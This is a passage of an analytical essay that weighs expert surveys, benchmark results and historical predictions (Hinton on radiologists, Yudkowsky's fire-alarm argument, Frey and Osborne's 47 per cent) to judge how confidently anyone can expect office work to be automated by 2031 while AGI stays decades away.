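On average, the experts also gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter to society at least as much as agriculture has. Their forecast for AGI by 2039 was 20 per cent. The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with medians, but it suggests that some of the panel think AI could transform society before anyone agrees that AGI exists.

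### Economists' forecasts for 2030 and 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, covers work in much more detail. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Respondents read descriptions of three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030 and estimated how likely a future panel of experts would be to choose each one as the best match for what actually happened.

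| Scenario for the end of 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Superforecasters' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 45.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| Rapid | Surpass people in most cognitive and physical tasks | 14.0% | 12.6% |

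The scenarios describe feasible automation, since a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers, so it comes closest to our forecaster's prediction for 2031. Hardly anyone seems to share the forecaster's confidence in it. At least three-quarters of both the economists and the AI experts gave the scenario a probability of 20 per cent or less. Some might be more confident in a milder forecast that left out physical work.

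Even if the rapid scenario came true, the economists didn't expect most people to stop working. Their main measure was the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025. The median economist expected 61.0 per cent in 2030 and 58.3 per cent in 2050. Under the rapid scenario, the forecasts were 59.3 and 55.0 per cent. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline to 55.0 per cent to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs. The measure understates displacement, because our paralegal would still count if she lost her job and kept looking for another.

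Forecasts of economic growth follow the same pattern. The median economist forecast growth of 2.5 per cent a year up to 2030, close to the recent average, and 3.3 per cent in the rapid scenario. Among economists who explained their forecasts, the most common reason was that new technologies take a long time to spread. The economists were also very unsure what a world with highly capable AI would look like. Their pooled forecasts for the rapid scenario give about a 14 per cent chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults will be in the labour force by 2050.

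Many economists therefore hold nearly the reverse of the view that AGI is far away but AI will soon automate most work. They think AI might be able to do a great deal by 2030, but they expect employers to keep using people for most of it. These two beliefs are consistent, because employers may adopt a technology long after it becomes feasible.

LEAP's panel answered the same question about the three scenarios in February and early March 2026, and its median expert gave the rapid scenario 20 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. If the rapid scenario led to AGI by 2039 four times out of five, it would account for 16 of the 20 percentage points. The other four would have to cover every future in which progress is slow or moderate up to 2030, giving AGI by 2039 only a 5 per cent chance in those futures. That seems low for a world in which AI may already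 be completing five-day software projects. The experts may still be consistent, because the figures are medians from surveys about two months apart, the rapid scenario only has to be the best match of the three, and both questions are about what a panel will say.

### Checking forecasts for coherence

Karger and colleagues also checked whether each person's answers were consistent. The probabilities of the three scenarios had to add up to 100 per cent, and their overall forecast had to fit their forecasts for each scenario. For example, someone who expects 62 per cent of adults to be in the labour force if AI progress is slow, 61 per cent if it is moderate and 59 per cent if it is rapid can't expect 64 per cent overall, because one of the three scenarios has to happen.

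The researchers emailed people whose answers failed a check and invited them to revise. They then dropped forecasts that still lay outside the range of the person's own scenarios. Their chart of labour force forecasts includes 60 of the 69 economists but only 226 of the 401 members of the public, so about one economist in eight and more than two-fifths of the public left at least one such contradiction uncorrected. Some of them may have ignored the email. The corrections made little difference to the group medians, so a group's median can look sensible even when many of its members' answers are inconsistent.

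None of these checks compared a date for AGI with a forecast about automation. But if so many people contradict themselves about a single number within one questionnaire, many would probably also contradict themselves about AGI and office work, especially if they answered the two questions months apart.

### What people expect for their own jobs

A more recent survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, the company that published the research. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, but only 5 per cent of US workers expected this of their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength.

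US adults were much more likely to expect impressive feats from AI than to expect it to be able to do their jobs. 39 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Perhaps they agree with Patel that brilliant research can be easier for a machine than an ordinary job, or they find it easier to imagine AI automating someone else's job than their own.

These results appear to conflict with Karger and colleagues' findings about why people disagree. Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff and the public differed over what AI would be able to do but linked AI's abilities to unemployment in similar ways. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Both could be right, since the first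 study compared an AI company's staff with the public and the second compared experts with each other. If the finding about experts holds more widely, agreeing on a date for AGI would do little to resolve disagreements about jobs.

### Short and long timelines compared

If people who expect AGI soon were clearly better at predicting AI's progress, that would be a reason to trust their dates. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts about AI in 2025 that 421 people made in a survey run by the website AI Digest. The forecasters also gave a date for HLMI, defined much as AI Impacts defines it. Those who expected it by 2030 tended to predict higher scores on tests related to AI research than those who expected it later.

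The two groups were about equally accurate on these tests. People with the earlier dates scored −0.014 on average, and people with the later dates scored +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The small difference between the averages could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

Epoch AI points out that a person can expect AI to do very well on such tests and still expect AGI late, if they think the tests are a poor guide to how close AGI is. Its example is Ege Erdil, who differs greatly with Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, on when AGI will arrive. A crucial part of their disagreement is about what the tests mean. A person who distrusts the tests can coherently expect both rapid progress and distant AGI, but, as with the first-step fallacy, the same doubt applies to forecasts of automation.

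The comparison is less informative about people who put AGI decades away. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 per cent expected it by 2040, so about four-fifths of the group with "long" timelines expected it in the 2030s. At most a tenth of the sample, or about 40 people, expected it after 2040. Most respondents came to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, which probably don't attract many people who think AGI is far away.

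## The view that neither claim deserves confidence

A sceptic can accept that the two claims are consistent but argue that nobody knows enough about AI to be confident of either. Our forecaster has to be at least 70 per cent sure both that AI will have automated most office work by 2031 and that there will be no AGI before 2045. That requires knowing which abilities AI will soon have, which it will lack for another 18 years, and which of them office jobs need. AGI has its broad sense here, and automation means feasible automation unless the discussion is about employment.

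Suppose a single rate of progress governs both milestones, and the forecaster is about 70 per cent confident of an estimate of it to within a factor of two either way. The fastest rate in that range is four times the slowest. To be that confident that both claims are true, the forecaster needs them to hold across a range about that wide. AI must master most office work within five years even at the slowest rate, and AGI must take at least 18 years even at the fastest, which means at least 72 years at the slowest. AGI must therefore need more than 14 times as much further progress as office automation does. If the forecaster knows the rate only to within a factor of three, AGI must need more than 32 times as much. AGI might need that much more progress, but nobody has found a way to measure the ratio.

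### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this kind of doubt in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He was arguing with people who thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe and who expected a clear sign when it was time to start. His title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of the time when two actors beside them ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but people leave when they hear one because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm and that every sign of it would remain open to dispute.

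This has held up fairly well. Heads of AI companies now say openly that AGI is near, while the median expert on the LEAP panel expects it in 2050.

Yudkowsky cites experts who underestimated how close they were to a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. To know that AGI is decades away, a researcher would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find.

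In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, described how little researchers knew about what AI still lacked. If the brain is a million separate tricks that evolution produced, he said, AI has very far to go. If it is more like 23 general mechanisms, researchers might already have many of them. Someone who can't rule out either possibility has little basis for being 90 per cent sure of a date.

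Yudkowsky chose examples of experts who were too pessimistic, but there are also many examples of experts who were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasts of driverless cars were also too optimistic. The historical record is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't show that AGI is close. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters of earlier technologies said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" all along.

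A reader of the essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always another 20 rolls, even when the next roll will be a one. If each roll is a year, someone who says on this basis that AGI is 20 years away should give only a 40 per cent chance of reaching 2045 without it. To be 90 per cent sure of reaching 2045 without AGI, they would need a die with more than 170 sides.

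### The least impressive feat

Yudkowsky once heard a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, on which the best programs then scored 50 to 60 per cent. These schemas test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to, for example that "it" means the trophy in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big".

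A new method reached about 70 per cent within months. Language models got to around 90 per cent in 2019, so the panellist was probably right about the two years, but only narrowly.

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knows what AI can't do in ten years should easily be able to say what it can't do in two, since whatever is impossible by the later date is impossible by the earlier one. But his question is hard because it asks for the *least* impressive impossible feat, and finding that means locating the exact limit of what AI will be able to do. A sports fan can be sure that nobody will run a marathon in an hour next year without knowing whether anyone will beat the current record. Similarly, a researcher might reasonably be sure that AGI won't arrive within two years without knowing whether AI will be able to handle a dishwasher by then.

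This defence works for someone who holds only the distant-AGI claim. A person who holds both claims predicts that AI will be able to do most office work by 2031 but will still fall short of AGI in 2044. That requires knowing roughly what AI will and won't be able to do on both dates, which the panel found difficult to predict even two years ahead.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also said it might take ten years, and that he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The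 economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed.

At the time Hinton also thought AGI was remote. In 2015 he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected it "no sooner than 2070", The New Yorker reported. In a 2016 interview with Robinson, in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, he said it might be a very long time before computers understood jokes or poetry as well as people do. He therefore held a small version of both beliefs without contradiction. He expected AI to take over the main task of one occupation soon, and he thought AGI was more than fifty years away.

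Hinton has since moved his date for AGI closer and his date for the automation of radiology further away. By 2023 he thought AI might outsmart people in 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. The number of practising radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Hospitals can't find enough of them, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The date of AGI is still open, so his first forecast may yet prove better than his second. But few people understood neural networks better than Hinton did, and he lost confidence in the pair of forecasts within a decade.

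In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton explained why his forecast was wrong. AI helped radiologists work faster and more cheaply, so hospitals ordered more scans. Hinton said he had also known too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a job where he only read scans.

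Gans reports that diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. Caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. If AI had taken over all diagnosis and the rest of the work had grown at the same rate as caseloads, hospitals would still have needed about 83 per cent as many radiologists as before (1.25 × 2/3). Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would therefore have been bad even if he had been right about the scans.

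Hinton was also too early about the scans. Gans notes that most radiology programs look for a single condition in one type of image, so covering a modest part of a radiologist's day would take dozens of them. In 2025 Hinton said that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

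Gans takes the radiologists' success as a hopeful sign for other workers, because radiology had looked so exposed to AI. This seems too optimistic. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and most occupations have no such protection. Hinton expects AI to replace everyone in call centres, where he thinks lower costs won't create much more demand.

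### Lee's two forecasts

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former Google executive, is a clearer example than IBM's Arvind Krishna because he made both forecasts in one television interview. In January 2019, he said in CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence* that AI would displace about 40 per cent of the world's jobs in 15 years, and that AGI would not come "within the next 30 years, and possibly never".

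When the interviewer repeated the 40 per cent figure, Lee changed "displaced" to "displaceable", which turned a forecast of job losses into one about what machines could do. He then said the change might take "15 or 25 years". Two years earlier he had said AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs", according to Fortune (2024). People usually repeat his forecast as a single number, despite these large differences.

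Neither deadline has passed. Lee's 40 per cent is also less than "most", so his forecasts are easier to reconcile than our forecaster's. But he thought AGI was remote because he saw no way to explain love and compassion in terms of neural networks, and he then said it would be "irresponsible" to predict that researchers would solve such problems by a certain time. If he couldn't say when they would be solved, he had no good grounds for ruling out the next 30 years. Yudkowsky warns against concluding, as Lee did, that something is decades away because one doesn't see how to do it.

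Lee's examples of vulnerable workers included truck drivers, chefs and waiters, though he also expected AI to replace a lot of white-collar work. Since then, AI has advanced much further in programming and mathematics than in cooking. AI may still be able to do 40 per cent of jobs by 2034, but they may not be the jobs he expected.

### What the 47 per cent measured

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated how susceptible 702 occupations were to computerisation. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, the same 70 that Toby Walsh later showed to his experts. They then used a statistical model to estimate the probability that each of the 702 could be automated, based on the skills it requires. The most famous number in this debate, 47 per cent, is the share of US employment in occupations with a probability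 above 70 per cent, not a forecast of job losses.

*Oops* (2022), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, described Frey and Osborne's result as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of jobs within 20 years, and said this hadn't happened, though only nine of the 20 years had passed. More importantly, Frey and Osborne had not tried to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Osborne and Frey (2018) objected in *Automation and the future of work* that their study "wasn't even a prediction".

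The misreading is partly their own fault, because the 2013 paper suggested that the susceptible jobs might be automatable within "perhaps a decade or two". But the number concerns feasibility and has no firm date, so healthy employment figures don't refute it, and it can't justify 80 per cent confidence that anything will happen by 2031.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

In other cases AI improved faster than experts expected. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said it would take at least twenty more years of research for a machine to describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system didn't understand what it saw. He may have been right, but that wouldn't matter to an employer who needs captions. A forecast that depends on the meaning of "understand" is also hard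 to check.

The LEAP panel gave forecasts that are easier to check. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best AI to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

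That set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 15 and 58 per cent. A reader also pointed out that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one. So the jump in ability was probably smaller than it looks, but the experts had still expected that score to take five more years. The top quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60 per cent by 2030.

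Something similar happened in spring 2026 with METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on 20 April, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours, so about five-sixths of the increase expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

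The premises of a confident argument about AGI can become outdated just as quickly. In October 2025, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1 per cent, partly because AI agents were failing and seemed unlikely to improve rapidly, and partly because no language model had made a new scientific discovery. AI's progress in software and mathematics has since weakened both reasons. Bouchard could still be right about 2032, because the essay's definition of AGI requires a system that learns from as few examples as a person does. But two of the essay's supporting arguments have weakened within a year, so 99.9 per cent confidence is no longer justified.

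Steven Byrnes replied to Bouchard that in 2018 nobody would have believed a description of what language models could do seven years later, so an obscure new method might also reach AGI in seven years. Bouchard answered that language models had not become AGI in that time. That is a fair objection to the idea that seven years is usually enough, but Byrnes was only asking for wider error bars, and his example is a good reason to put the chance above one in a thousand.

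People underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise, and overestimated how soon AI would replace radiologists and drive cars. Correcting for both errors would mean predicting AGI sooner, if the tests are any guide to it, and the automation of whole jobs later, which is the opposite of what our forecaster believes. This argument is weak because it rests on a handful of forecasts that became known for being wrong.

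### How much confidence is left

Doubt about long-range forecasts needn't extend to every forecast. The median expert forecast for METR's test implied a doubling about every seven months, which was right about the direction but too slow by some months. Someone who extends a well-measured trend by a year can reasonably be quite confident that AI will reach a particular score, especially if they allow for a large jump when a new model comes out. Predicting how many paralegals a law firm could replace in five years is much harder, because that also depends on what paralegals do and which of their tasks the trend doesn't cover.

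"Nobody knows" is also not much help to people who have to make plans, such as a hospital deciding how many staff to train. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes a new 18-month course for the technologists who operate scanners, which costs the University of California, San Francisco $15,000 per trainee. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that AI would eliminate such a career, the job would have a 93 per cent chance of still existing at the end of the course. For a radiologist, who needs about ten years of medical school and residency, the same yearly risk would leave only a 60 per cent chance. The hospital can therefore open the course without a confident view of AGI, but a student choosing a specialty has more reason to worry.

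Conditional forecasts can help too. The American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership* projects that the country will have 20.9 per cent more radiologists in 2055 if they keep leaving the profession at the present rate and the number of training places stays the same. Planners can change the assumptions when they learn more. Yudkowsky wouldn't object to any of this, since his essay argues for acting under uncertainty. He says that if astronomers saw aliens due to reach Earth in thirty years, people would start preparing at once.

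The claim that AGI is far away still has some support, but probably not enough to justify 90 per cent confidence. The LEAP panel's answers vary widely and imply roughly a 70 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive before 2045. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, gave a similarly broad forecast in 2015, with a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never come. His forecast has not needed a major reversal, as Hinton's did.

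It is hard to justify a probability much above 50 per cent that most office work will be automated by 2031. AI is improving quickly at written tasks, but nobody has shown that it can learn a job over several months, and past forecasters have been bad at judging how much of a job depends on abilities like this. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 found no clear difference in accuracy between people with short and long timelines, so neither group has earned much more trust than the other.

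Someone who gives the first claim a 70 per cent chance and the second a 50 per cent chance must put the chance that both are true between 20 and 50 per cent. If the claims were independent, it would be 35 per cent. The combination is a serious possibility that an employer or a government might well plan for, but it is no more likely to be true than false.
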